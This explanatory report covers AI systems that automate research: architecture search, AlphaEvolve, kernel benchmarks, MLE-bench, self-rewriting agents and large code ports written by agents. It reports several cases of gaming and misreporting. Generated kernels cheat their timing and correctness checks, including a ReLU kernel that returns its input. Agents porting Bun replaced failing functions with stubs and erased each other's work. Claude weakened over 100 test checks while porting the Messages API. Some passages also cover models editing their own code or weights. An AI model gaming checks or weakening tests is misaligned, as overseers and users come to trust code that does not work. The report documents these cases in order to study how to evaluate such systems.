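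Perplexity also provides better evidence for the finalists. It measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better, and it averages over so many tokens that luck in the choice of test material hardly matters. On Wikipedia text, DeltaNet scored 17.00 and Mamba2 16.66, while the five finalists scored between 15.77 and 16.65. The new layers are probably a little better than DeltaNet at this size and with this training recipe, but their advantage on unfamiliar tests is too small to be sure of.

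Repeated training runs would settle much of this, but Xu and colleagues give only one score per design. They compare every new design with a single DeltaNet run, so if that run was unlucky, all the new designs look better than they should. In a later revision of the paper, they reran the search twice with a newer language model, collecting 120 results each time. The best designs from the two runs scored 2.52 and 2.43 out of 3, and the runs progressed at almost the same pace. This is decent evidence that the search is repeatable, but it doesn't show whether a finalist would beat DeltaNet again if both started from different random weights.

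### Tuning, speed and size

Xu and colleagues trained all the ASI-Arch models of a given size with the same recipe. This may favor the machine-found designs over DeltaNet, because the search kept designs that do well with that recipe, and the team describes no attempt to find the best recipe for DeltaNet.

The training recipe matters for language models too, as it did for picture classifiers. In *ArchSpace*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a single billion-weight architecture eleven times on about 150 billion tokens, varying only the learning rate and the batch size. The average test score ranged from 26.9 to 28.0. Changing the recipe alone therefore moved the score by 1.1 points, the same order of magnitude as ASI-Arch's 0.97, though the two figures come from different tests and aren't strictly comparable. The learning rate the team settled on was 3.6 times what they had predicted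 from smaller runs, so a recipe tuned on small models can't simply be carried over to larger ones.

The new layers are also slower. In Xu and colleagues' measurements, DeltaNet trains on 5,063 tokens per second and the finalists on 3,426 to 4,168. DeltaNet could therefore train on about 20% to 50% more text in the same time, but the comparison trained every model on the same amount. The finalists also need 16 to 23 gigabytes of memory where DeltaNet needs 11, and they process prompts at little more than half its speed. This is a serious drawback for a kind of layer whose main attraction is efficiency.

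The finalists were also much smaller than the leading open-weight models. Tan and colleagues list such models with up to 2.8 trillion weights, about two thousand times as many as the finalists had. It is unknown whether the gains would hold at that size, and a comparison at a single size can't show whether they would.

Wang and colleagues propose a better test. One trains both architectures at five levels of computation spanning a factor of 100, and fits a curve to each:

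L(C) = L∞ + α C^(−γ).

Here C is the amount of computation, L is the loss, and L∞ is the loss that would remain however much computation was used. If the new layer's curve is lower and stays lower as C grows, there is reason to expect a gain at larger scale. A fuller version of this formula, which also includes model size and training settings, predicted losses to within 0.5% for runs up to ten times larger than any used to fit it. The best ASI-Arch designs cut the loss by about 2% relative to Gated DeltaNet at 340 million weights, and a method this accurate should be able to detect whether that difference persists.

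### New ideas or recombinations

All five finalists send the text through several parallel paths, such as one that copies the input, one that looks at nearby tokens and one that uses DeltaNet's table. Small learned gates then set how much each path contributes, depending on the input. In most of the designs, the paths share a fixed total weight, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. FusionGatedFIRNet instead gives each path an independent gate, so that short-range and long-range information can both get through at full strength. It also adds an adjustable fading rate to the DeltaNet path, which is close to what Gated DeltaNet already does.

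Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the components of every design by origin. Among the 105 successful designs, it traced 48.6% of components to the library of human papers, 44.8% to lessons from the system's own earlier experiments and 6.6% to neither. The share of original ideas was higher among the other designs, at 10.4%. These percentages are rough, since a language model can easily label an idea as new when it fails to recognize the source. But they fit the designs themselves. The successful ones use gates and short-range filters, while exotic proposals such as physics-inspired mechanisms mostly failed.

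So ASI-Arch recombines known parts and tests the combinations far faster than people could. Much human work on architectures is also recombination, and Gated DeltaNet itself joins two existing ideas.

The team also had the system derive general rules from the 105 designs and apply them to other families of layers. In models with 340 million weights, this raised the average score of Mamba2 by 0.35 points, HGRN2 by 0.14 and GLA by 2.05. GLA started about two points behind the other two and ended level with them, so the rules may have added something the other two already had. The reported figure for each family is that of a selected variant, so selection may again have inflated the gains.

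### A scaling law for discovery?

The number of successful designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. An early version of the paper called this a scaling law for scientific discovery, and the current version still concludes that more computation reliably leads to more discoveries.

A straight-line rise in ASI-Arch's count of successful designs does not by itself show that the search is learning. The count includes every design that meets a fixed threshold, so it would rise in a straight line if every attempt had the same chance of success, just as the number of sixes rises steadily as one keeps rolling a die. The 105 successes are also not all separate discoveries. The list includes FusionGate-MS, FusionGate-MS3 and FusionGate-MS3E-Hybrid, and the team notes that some designs share a name because they are so similar.

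A law of progress would have to describe how good the best design gets as computation grows. The reruns give limited evidence of this, and the improvement they show is uneven. In one rerun, the best score was 2.35 after 20 results, had not changed after 100, and reached 2.52 by the 120th.

Xu and colleagues also compared their system, ASI-Arch, with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose program for evolving code, giving each 120 attempts with the same language model. ASI-Arch produced a usable design in 37.4% of attempts and OpenEvolve in 8.3%. The best accuracy was 35.0% for ASI-Arch and 34.1% for OpenEvolve. The difference in usable designs is large and surely real, but the difference in accuracy is harder to interpret because it compares the best of about 45 designs with the best of about ten.

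### AIRA: eleven agents and 24 hours

*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a project by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, splits the problem in two. In one part, AIRA-Compose, eleven agents arranged known building blocks into whole language models under a 24-hour budget. They tested candidates with millions of weights, and the most promising were then scaled up to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion. This produced 14 architectures, some of them variations on the transformer, the standard design built around attention, and the rest hybrids that mix attention with Mamba layers.

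According to Pepe and colleagues, the designs consistently beat Meta's Llama 3.2 architecture when both were trained from scratch with a billion weights. On question-answering and similar tasks, the best transformer variant improved accuracy by 2.4% and the best hybrid by 3.8%. They also report that other designs "scale" faster, apparently meaning that loss falls more steeply as training computation grows. One transformer variant scaled 54% faster than Llama 3.2, and one hybrid scaled 23% faster than Nemotron-2, Nvidia's human-designed hybrid. Some of each winner's margin will be luck, because the team had 14 designs and several measures to choose from and picked one pair of winners for accuracy and another for scaling.

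Llama 3.2 dates from 2024 and contains no Mamba layers, so a hybrid may beat it simply because it is a hybrid. Nemotron-2 is a harder comparison. The benchmark site Wizwand has compiled scores from the AIRA paper. Under *Question Answering and Reasoning on Downstream Average 0-shot*, it lists the best AIRA hybrid at an average of 60.5% and an approximate reconstruction of Nemotron-2 at 60.3%. The same AIRA design scores 60.2% in another configuration, slightly below the reconstruction, so the result is best called a tie.

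Like AIRA-Compose, the earlier framework *Composer* (2026) tests hybrids at small scale and enlarges the best. Its hybrid averages 59.9% on the same tasks. But in Wizwand's *Language Model Evaluation on DCLM Core*, another collection of tests, Composer's hybrid comes first with 49.3, against 49.1 for the best AIRA hybrid and 48.4 for the reconstructed Nemotron-2. Both machine-made designs beat the human one there by less than a point. These figures don't make clear whether the language-model agents add anything to the older search method.

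AIRA-Design gave 20 agents the harder task of writing new attention mechanisms instead of arranging existing blocks. On tests with very long inputs, the agents' best results fell 2.3% short of the best by human designers at matching documents and 2.6% short at classifying texts.

### Independent checks

Xu and colleagues have published ASI-Arch's code and all 105 designs, so anyone with enough graphics chips can test them. AIRA's designs are harder to test because its code has not been released, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)*.

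In *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 97 of the ASI-Arch designs on a small collection of Wikipedia text, once in ordinary form and once as spiking networks, whose units communicate in on-or-off pulses to save energy. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.30, meaning about 65% of pairs came out in the same order. Conversion to spikes may well change which design is best, but if the 97 designs are nearly equal in quality, two ordinary training runs would also rank them differently. Judging how much the spikes matter requires comparing two ordinary runs as a control.

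Zhao and colleagues then ran their own search for spiking designs. Their best one for language, NeuroGate, reached a perplexity of 26.4 on a larger Wikipedia collection, compared with 27.5 for an ordinary DeltaNet. It is encouraging that a different team using a different search method also beat DeltaNet. But this is a limited replication, because the design is new and was again the best of a selected few.

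### Whether anyone uses these designs

So far, no deployed frontier model has been documented as using an architecture that a language model invented. Tan and colleagues catalogued 59 model releases from 14 families, up to September 2026, and looked more closely at eleven of the strongest open-weight models. They credit none of these models' attention designs to automated search. Three of the eleven, all from Alibaba's Qwen3.8 family, use three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer that can look up individual tokens. Gated DeltaNet is the human-designed linear attention layer that came last in ASI-Arch's final test. All eleven models keep some way of looking up individual tokens, whereas ASI-Arch searched for a linear layer that worked better by itself. A company would want to know how such a layer performs when combined with layers that can look up individual tokens.

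The absence of documented cases is weak evidence about the quality of machine-found designs. Tan and colleagues classified designs without investigating who or what came up with them, and companies with closed models disclose little about their architectures. Wang and colleagues note that even for open models, public reports rarely record which ideas a team tried, which it dropped and why. They also find that academic papers make up about a third of the work on language-model architectures but get less than a tenth of the citations, so a good layer from a university group could go unused for years whether a person or a machine designed it.

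## Experiments on speeding up training code, GPU kernels and agent programs

Google already trains its Gemini models with the help of code that a language model found. Faster code is easier to trust than a new architecture because a computer can check that it produces the same results as the original program in less time. A new architecture changes what a model computes, so researchers have to test it again at full size.

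This work also suits the loop of proposing, running and scoring because each attempt takes little computing time. ASI-Arch, by contrast, needed about 11 hours on a graphics chip (GPU) for each layer it tested. Much of the work on speed concerns kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a GPU or similar processor. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) times a kernel by running it three times to warm up the chip and then ten more times to measure its speed. Luck usually affects such timings less than benchmark scores, although changes in the chip's clock speed can distort them.

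### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve is a general system for improving programs, built at Google DeepMind. The user supplies a description of the problem, a working program to start from, and a scorer that returns one or more numbers. Comments in the starting program mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that comes down to this:

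```
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = pick programs from the database
    prompt = instructions + examples + parent, with their scores
    edit   = language model's reply to the prompt
    child  = parent with the edit applied
    scores = evaluate(child)
    add child and scores to the database
```

The language model usually replies with edits instead of a whole program. Each edit quotes a passage of the current code and gives its replacement. The version that Novikov and colleagues describe uses two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and produces most of the suggestions, while the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributes better ones. The system can also have a language model write part of the prompt, and it keeps the prompts that lead to good programs.

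The scorer can start by running new programs on small, easy tests. Only programs that do well go on to tests that need more computing. This lets AlphaEvolve use scorers that take around 100 hours of computing per candidate. Its predecessor, FunSearch, could only use scorers that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. FunSearch also needed millions of replies from the language model, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands.

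A search that keeps only its best program, as Gu and colleagues' did, can get stuck on one approach. AlphaEvolve's database uses ideas from two older methods that help prevent this. MAP-Elites, which *KernelFoundry* (2026) also applies to kernels, sorts programs into a grid by how they work, for instance by how they use the chip's memory. It keeps the best program in each cell, even if programs in other cells are faster. Island methods split the population into groups that evolve mostly separately.

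Novikov and colleagues tested whether evolution matters by running a version that always gave the language model the same starting program. Many architecture searches lack this kind of control. The version without evolution did clearly worse than the full system on both problems they tried, as did a version with no background information in the prompt. But both problems were mathematical, so the comparison doesn't show how much evolution helps in speeding up a kernel.

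One of the two was finding ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. The schoolbook method for two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, and a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Anyone can check such a result exactly, which is rarely true of a claim that one network is better than another.

People still have to write the scorer, and estimates of how long this takes differ widely. Google DeepMind's announcement of its system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says that the team could set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts who used AlphaEvolve and found that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. The experts discovered many of these constraints only after seeing early results.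 Both estimates may be right, because a scorer that runs is quicker to write than one that rewards only what its author wants.

### What Google gained

The best-documented gain in AI training comes from a kernel that multiplies large matrices while Gemini trains. The kernel cuts the matrices into tiles and processes them separately. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and several other details. Engineers had written a rule for choosing it, and AlphaEvolve evolved a new one. The new rule could not make the kernel give wrong answers, because it only sets the tile size.

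Novikov and colleagues at Google collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, let AlphaEvolve optimise for half of the shapes and kept the other half for testing. They report that the new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' rule did, and that this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

Together they show how much of the training time the kernel took up. Call that share f. If the kernel runs 1.23 times as fast, the new training time is

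(1 − f) + f/1.23 = 0.99,

which gives f = 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.053, or about 5%. Reading "23% faster" as 23% less time gives 4.3%. The rounding of the 1% matters more. If the true saving was anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, the share was between about 3% and 8%. By Amdahl's law, even a kernel that took no time at all would have shortened Gemini's training by only about 5%.

AlphaEvolve also saved engineering time, though Google's accounts differ on how much. According to the paper, tuning the kernel used to take several months and now takes days. According to the announcement, published the same week, the time fell from weeks to days.

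Google reports three other uses in its computing systems:

- AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula that helps decide which machine in a data centre should run each job. Google first tested it in a simulator, on recent data that the search had not used, and then measured the effect after introducing it everywhere. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.
- On one model that Google runs on GPUs, AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for attention, by 32%. It did so by editing code that a compiler had already optimised. The scorer compared outputs on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for all possible inputs.
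- In a circuit for Google's own AI chips, AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits. Software that Google uses later in the design process independently found the same improvement.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next chips. It also reported that one customer, the payments company Klarna, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and another, the chemistry software company Schrödinger, trained and ran its models about four times faster. These numbers come from a promotional page that doesn't describe the customers' original code. The gains are much larger than the 1% at Google, whose engineers had already spent years making training efficient. Most of the difference may come from how much the original code could be improved.

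### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic regularly tests new Claude models by having them speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The test resembles a speedrun, a race to train a small model to a set standard in the least time. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. The company estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

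If the original code took 52 minutes to run, Opus 4 would cut that to about 17 minutes, the researcher to 13 minutes and Mythos Preview to one minute. The researcher's figure is what a person can achieve in most of a working day, and someone with several weeks might speed the code up much more.

Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was and should not be read as a real-world training speed-up. A 52-fold speed-up means that more than 98% of the original running time was avoidable. Large companies' training code has far less waste, judging by the 1% saving that AlphaEvolve found in Gemini's.

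The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code. The increase from 3 to 52 is strong evidence that Claude became much better at this kind of task within a year, if the correctness checks are sound. Anthropic makes the models and also designed and ran the test, and it does not describe the checks in its account.

### Kernels that only looked fast

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that wrote kernels for Nvidia's chips, and reported large speed-ups. Outside engineers soon found that some of the kernels did not do what they were supposed to. The system had exploited weaknesses in the code that checked and timed its output. Sakana acknowledged the problem and revised its claims.

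This is reward hacking, and it doesn't require any intent to deceive, because a kernel that skips a calculation runs faster than one that performs it. *MusaCoder* (2026) lists other tricks found in generated kernels. Some call the standard library they were meant to outperform, some keep computing after the timer stops, and some change the benchmark's settings.

Zhang and colleagues found a simple case in which a kernel passed a KernelBench test by skipping the calculation. KernelBench, a public benchmark from 2025, tests whether a language model can replace 250 pieces of PyTorch code with faster kernels that return the same results. One problem is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The test inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, so ReLU would leave them unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that simply returned its input if it had the same shape as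 the test input. The kernel passed, with a measured speed-up of 374 times. It calculated ReLU correctly on inputs of any other shape, so testing it with different shapes would not have exposed the shortcut.

Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the values of the test inputs but kept their shapes, because a programmer may legitimately write a kernel for one input size. Every kernel also had to be correct when the values were three times as large, a hundredth as large, or negative.

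Their other correction was to the PyTorch code that the kernels were compared against. Recent Nvidia chips have units that multiply matrices much faster at slightly lower precision. PyTorch can use them after a one-line change to its settings, but KernelBench left this option off. A generated kernel that used the units would therefore get credit for a speedup that was already available in PyTorch.

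Zhang and colleagues gave seven models one prompt per problem, took five answers from each and kept the fastest correct one. Under the usual scoring, GPT-5.5's kernels ran 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average. With both corrections the figure fell to 0.88, so the kernels were typically slower than PyTorch. The other six models scored lower than GPT-5.5, between 0.47 and 0.80.

These are geometric means, so a kernel that runs twice as fast and one that runs half as fast cancel out. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems. If the user keeps only the fast kernels, the model is more useful than its mean of 0.88 suggests.

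On the hundred problems that involve a single operation, the hidden tests alone lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.37 to 1.17. On problems with a chain of operations, the new baseline caused most of the drop, lowering the average from 1.67 to 0.88. Across the whole benchmark, the new baseline alone affected 21.2% of the problems, the hidden tests alone 11.6%, and both together 2.4%. Most of the inflation in the average therefore came from an unfair comparison rather than outright cheating.

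The strict baseline is also open to challenge. Someone who runs PyTorch with the default settings would get faster code from a kernel that uses the special units, but the corrected score doesn't credit the model for using them. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the test in BF16, a lower-precision number format in which PyTorch uses those units by default. In that test, GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on chains of operations. Much of this gain comes from fusion, which combines several operations into one kernel so that the chip doesn't have to store and reload the intermediate results. However, 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels needed more memory than the original code.

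### What better scorers changed

After making both corrections, Zhang and colleagues asked two language models to inspect the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and a manual check found that four were cheating. When the team generated those kernels again without telling the model what the test inputs looked like, the tricks no longer worked. GPT-5.5 was both an inspector and one of the models under inspection, so a fully independent audit might find more.

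Other groups have also tightened their scorers. MusaCoder's scorer sorts every answer into one of five categories: code that does not compile, code that crashes, wrong results, cheating, and valid timings. Because cheating has its own category, the system can avoid rewarding it during training. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026) lists several newer benchmarks, among them robust-kbench, a hardened version of KernelBench by a group that includes Sakana researchers. SOL-ExecBench, from March 2026, compares kernels with the fastest speed the hardware could theoretically reach, so a slow baseline cannot inflate the score.

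Zhang and colleagues use four fixed sets of inputs, which a model could learn to anticipate. This risk is greater when a model gets feedback and can try again, because it can learn about the tests from each failure.

Repeated attempts now also produce the largest gains. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (November 2026) presents MLEvolver, an agent that keeps revising its own solutions. On KernelBench's fifty complete networks, its kernels averaged 2.08 times PyTorch's speed after ten rounds and 2.99 times after a hundred. They were faster than PyTorch on 94% of the networks and more than twice as fast on 62%. Under Zhang and colleagues' stricter rules, GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on only 32% of the same networks, with five separate attempts and no feedback.

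The gap between 94% and 32% reflects both the benefit of feedback and any difference in scoring. MLEvolver compares its kernels with PyTorch's "eager" mode, which runs one operation at a time. PyTorch also has a compiler that fuses operations automatically, and most engineers would have no reason to use a kernel unless it beat that compiler. The ranking of the search methods is more reliable, because MLEvolver and two older systems, AIDE and OpenEvolve, worked on the same problems. AIDE beat PyTorch on about 78% of the networks and OpenEvolve on 70%. Over the last fifty rounds, MLEvolver's average speed-up rose by 11.9%, compared with 0.8% for AIDE and 5.2% for OpenEvolve.

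### MLE-bench: whole machine-learning projects

MLE-bench, a benchmark from OpenAI, tests more of an engineer's job than kernel writing does. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. An agent has to prepare the data, choose and train a model, and submit predictions. It earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if its score would have earned one in the original competition.

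The best result in Du, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MLEvolve*, is a medal in 65.3% of the competitions, averaged over three runs. Their agent, MLEvolve (which is not the same system as MLEvolver), had 12 hours and one graphics chip for each competition. It won gold in 34.7% and beat the median human contestant in 76.0%. On the hardest competitions its medal rate was 46.7%. Du and colleagues compare it with published results for earlier agents, including these:

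| Agent | Language model | Hours | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 17.1% |
| ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 29.3% |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 | 35.1% |
| FM-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 43.6% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | 56.4% |
| AIBuildAI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 63.1% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 65.3% |

MLEvolve treats each complete solution as a point on a branching tree. A new solution earns −1 if it fails to run, 1 if it runs, and 2 if it is also the best on its branch so far. To choose where to continue, the search gives each option i the value

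Q_i + c √(ln(N + 1) / N_i),

where Q_i is the average reward from that option, N_i is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to the point above it, and c sets how much the search values the unknown.

Suppose one branch has averaged 1.4 over ten attempts and a second has scored 1 on its only attempt. With c = 1, their values are about 1.9 and 2.6, so the search tries the second branch. With c = 0.2, they are about 1.5 and 1.3, so it returns to the first. As time runs out, MLEvolve lowers c and becomes more likely to skip the tree and pick one of the best solutions found anywhere. When a branch stops improving, MLEvolve shows the language model good solutions from other branches.

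Du and colleagues tested these features on the 22 easiest competitions, a set called MLE-bench Lite. The full system won medals in 18 of them, compared with 15 without its search method, 15 without its memory of earlier attempts, and 16 when it had to rewrite the whole program every time. All three features seem to help, but differences of two or three competitions are too small to rank them reliably.

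The rise from 17.1% to 65.3% reflects both better language models and better scaffolds. AIDE with o1-preview won medals in 35.9% of the Lite competitions. In the November comparison with MLEvolver, AIDE won medals in 13 of the 22, or 59%, probably mostly because it used a newer model. The scaffold also made a difference with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averaged 66.6% on the Lite set in tests by the Chinese company MiniMax, described in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), and 80.3% inside MLEvolve. Neither comparison is properly controlled, because the time limits and other conditions differed between the studies.

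Medal counts can also exaggerate small differences, because a tiny gain in accuracy can move an entry into the medals in a crowded contest. MLEvolver won 16 medals on the Lite set to AIDE's 13, but it led by only 1.4% on the same study's overall score.

The agents may also have had advantages over the human contestants. The competitions are old and public, so a language model may have read discussions of the winning entries. MLEvolve starts with a collection of recommended models compiled partly from competition websites, and some of these models may not have existed when the original contestants took part. A 65.3% medal rate shows that agents can handle a complete, well-defined machine-learning project, but it is weaker evidence that they would have beaten those contestants on equal terms.

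### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

A scaffold is an ordinary program, so a coding agent can edit its own scaffold. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in May 2025, an agent repeatedly modifies its own code. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and adds successful ones to an archive, from which later changes can start. The archive serves the same purpose as AlphaEvolve's database, but it stores versions of the agent itself.

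This works for programming because an agent that programs better should also be better at rewriting itself. But getting better at other tasks, such as reviewing scientific papers, does not make an agent better at editing code. According to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*, the original system scored close to zero outside programming unless people adapted it by hand.

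Researchers at Meta, the University of British Columbia and elsewhere responded with hyperagents. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part performs the task and the other changes the program, including its own code. On Polyglot, a programming benchmark, the score rose from 0.084 to 0.267, about the same as the original Darwin Gödel Machine achieved. On predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, it rose from 0.0 to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for an established system. The starting score of zero suggests that the first agent gave no usable answers, since guessing would do better on a yes-or-no question.

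The hyperagents began as little more than a single call to a language model. They then added a record of past performance and a memory for lessons learned, which many scaffolds designed by people already have. Part of the gain, as with Anthropic's speed-up, came from starting with something so basic.

Another experiment tested whether the ability to improve carries over to a new subject. The team took hyperagents that had evolved on paper reviewing and robotics and had them build agents for grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, their gain was 0.630, while hyperagents that had not evolved and agents from the original Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing. After further rounds of improvement, the evolved hyperagents' advantage was no longer statistically significant.

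People still controlled the tasks and the outer loop that runs the experiment, which the hyperagents could not change. When the team let the hyperagents redesign the method for choosing which version to build on, the result beat random choice but did worse than methods designed by people. The team warns that such agents might learn to exploit flaws in their tests, known as reward hacking, which would be harder to spot in a program that keeps rewriting itself.

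In all these experiments, the language model's weights stayed the same while the program around it changed. A person can read that program and restore an earlier version. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues instead had a model write its own training examples and settings, then used them to update its weights through ordinary training.

In a November 2026 preprint by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues, a model with 27 billion weights wrote code that changed some of those weights directly, without training. This account is from The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by the newspaper's automated newsroom, which found no independent replication. The best edit raised accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In the eight sessions reported for this version of the experiment, the model submitted three edits and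 withdrew the other five. Two of the three smaller models the researchers tried damaged themselves. Every session started from the original weights, so the improvements did not build on one another.

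## Whole programs written by models: case reports and coding benchmarks

In May 2026, one engineer and several dozen Claude agents translated a 535,496-line program into another programming language in 11 days. The experiments described so far changed one layer, kernel or scaffold at a time. A program this large has thousands of parts that have to work together. Nobody can read all of the new code before people start using it, so developers need other evidence that it works.

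### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

The program was Bun, which runs JavaScript outside the web browser, installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes the project in unusual detail in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of the company's Claude Fable 5.

Sumner had written Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers decide when the program releases memory. Releasing the same memory twice can crash the program, and forgetting to release it makes memory use grow. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler (which turns source code into a form a machine can run) rejects many of the mistakes that cause crashes.

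Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then went through every field of every data structure, determined how long its memory had to last, and recorded the answers in a table. After a trial on three files, he started the agents on all 1,448.

The work ran as about 50 workflows, most of them loops with fixed roles. One agent wrote or repaired a piece of code, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. At the peak, 64 agents ran at once and produced about 1,300 lines a minute.

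None of that code worked at first. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation itself took about two days. Most of the remaining time went into making the result run, and each stage had its own automatic check:

1. The compiler listed about 16,000 errors, and the agents worked through them one part of the program at a time.
2. The agents repaired the commands that crashed, starting with the one that prints the version number.
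3. They ran Bun's existing tests and fixed the failures. Two days after the first run on the build servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

Bun's tests were the main measure of the new code. The team had written them in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they worked on the Rust version without translation. On one Linux system the suite contains 60,624 tests, which make about 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the code on 14 May, once every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

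His own job was mostly to fix the process. Early on, agents that shared a folder used version-control commands that set aside or erased one another's work, so he banned those commands. When he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the failing functions with empty stand-ins and added long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and a few hours later the agents stopped doing this. He also read a lot of the Rust alongside the original Zig.

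By July the team knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. A command inside Zig's `assert` always runs, but Rust's `debug_assert!` is removed from the version that users receive. In one place this also removed a necessary command, though the debugging version kept working. An agent had also left in a temporary number, which cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit.

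The new version also fixes 128 bugs and runs 2% to 5% faster. In a test that builds the same project 2,000 times, it uses 609 megabytes of memory, compared with 6,745 before. Some of these gains, however, came from further work on the Rust code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version since 17 June. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy.

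Sumner estimates that the model use cost about $165,000 at public prices, and that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. By that estimate, the port was about 33 times faster in calendar time, but this counts only the time until the code was merged. Claude Code adopted the port after 45 days, which is about 8 times faster than a year, and as of 8 July Bun had not yet had an official Rust release. The year is also a guess about a manual port that Sumner thinks would never have happened. The realistic alternative was to keep fixing memory bugs one at a time.

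### Two ports of the TypeScript compiler

The TypeScript compiler checks programs for mistakes such as using text where the code needs a number. In July 2026 Microsoft released a new version, written in Go, which the company says is about ten times faster than the old one. In October the developer Theo Browne published tsc-rs, a Rust port that agents wrote.

Browne had already tried to rewrite the TypeScript compiler in Rust with OpenAI's models, according to Alexander Antipov (2026) in *$24 047 за две недели. Claude переписал компилятор TypeScript на Rust*. Over several months, he used more than $400,000 worth of those models at API prices. That attempt produced over 1.3 million lines of Rust but reached only about 84% compatibility. He then switched to Claude Opus 5.5 and had a working version after about ten hours. Refining it took another two weeks and $24,047.

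The difference in cost isn't due only to the models, because the successful attempt also had a better starting point. Claude translated Microsoft's new Go compiler instead of the older JavaScript one, so it started from a design that already worked. By then, Browne also had months of experience with what goes wrong.

The Go compiler also served as the standard for judging tsc-rs, which passes all 184,773 tests ported from it. On 120 public projects, the two compilers' outputs differ only because of known problems or where the Go compiler's output depends on the order in which its steps happen to run. On 60 public repositories, tsc-rs takes about half as long as the Go compiler. Browne says he has not examined the code line by line, and he labels the port experimental in its public repository, pingdotgg's *ts-rust*.

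Max Schwenk (2026), in *tsrs*, announced another Rust port by agents in the same month. It cut type-checking time at his company, Owner.com, from 80 seconds to 7. Two separate successes make it less likely that either developer just got lucky. They are also striking because Microsoft's engineers had considered Rust before choosing Go. "We tried Rust, and it just wasn't feasible," Anders Hejlsberg, who leads TypeScript's design, told Microsoft's developer site.

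A port also has to keep up with the original, and the price of the first working version doesn't include that work. The internet company Cloudflare and the toolmaker VoidZero are now developing Schwenk's version with him. In their announcement, *Introducing tsrs* (2026), they say that the port must follow the TypeScript team's decisions closely or it will become incompatible.

### Passing the tests and still getting it wrong

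Anthropic's port of its Messages API from Python to Rust showed that new code can pass nearly all its tests and still behave differently from the code it replaces. Customers' programs and Anthropic's own apps use this API to send requests to Claude. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. By April the Rust version passed about 98% of the tests. But when engineers compared the two versions on real traffic, the versions matched on only about a quarter of the inputs, according to menow.fr's *Claude a aidé Anthropic à réécrire son API*. Claude had also weakened more than 100 of the tests' checks while porting them.

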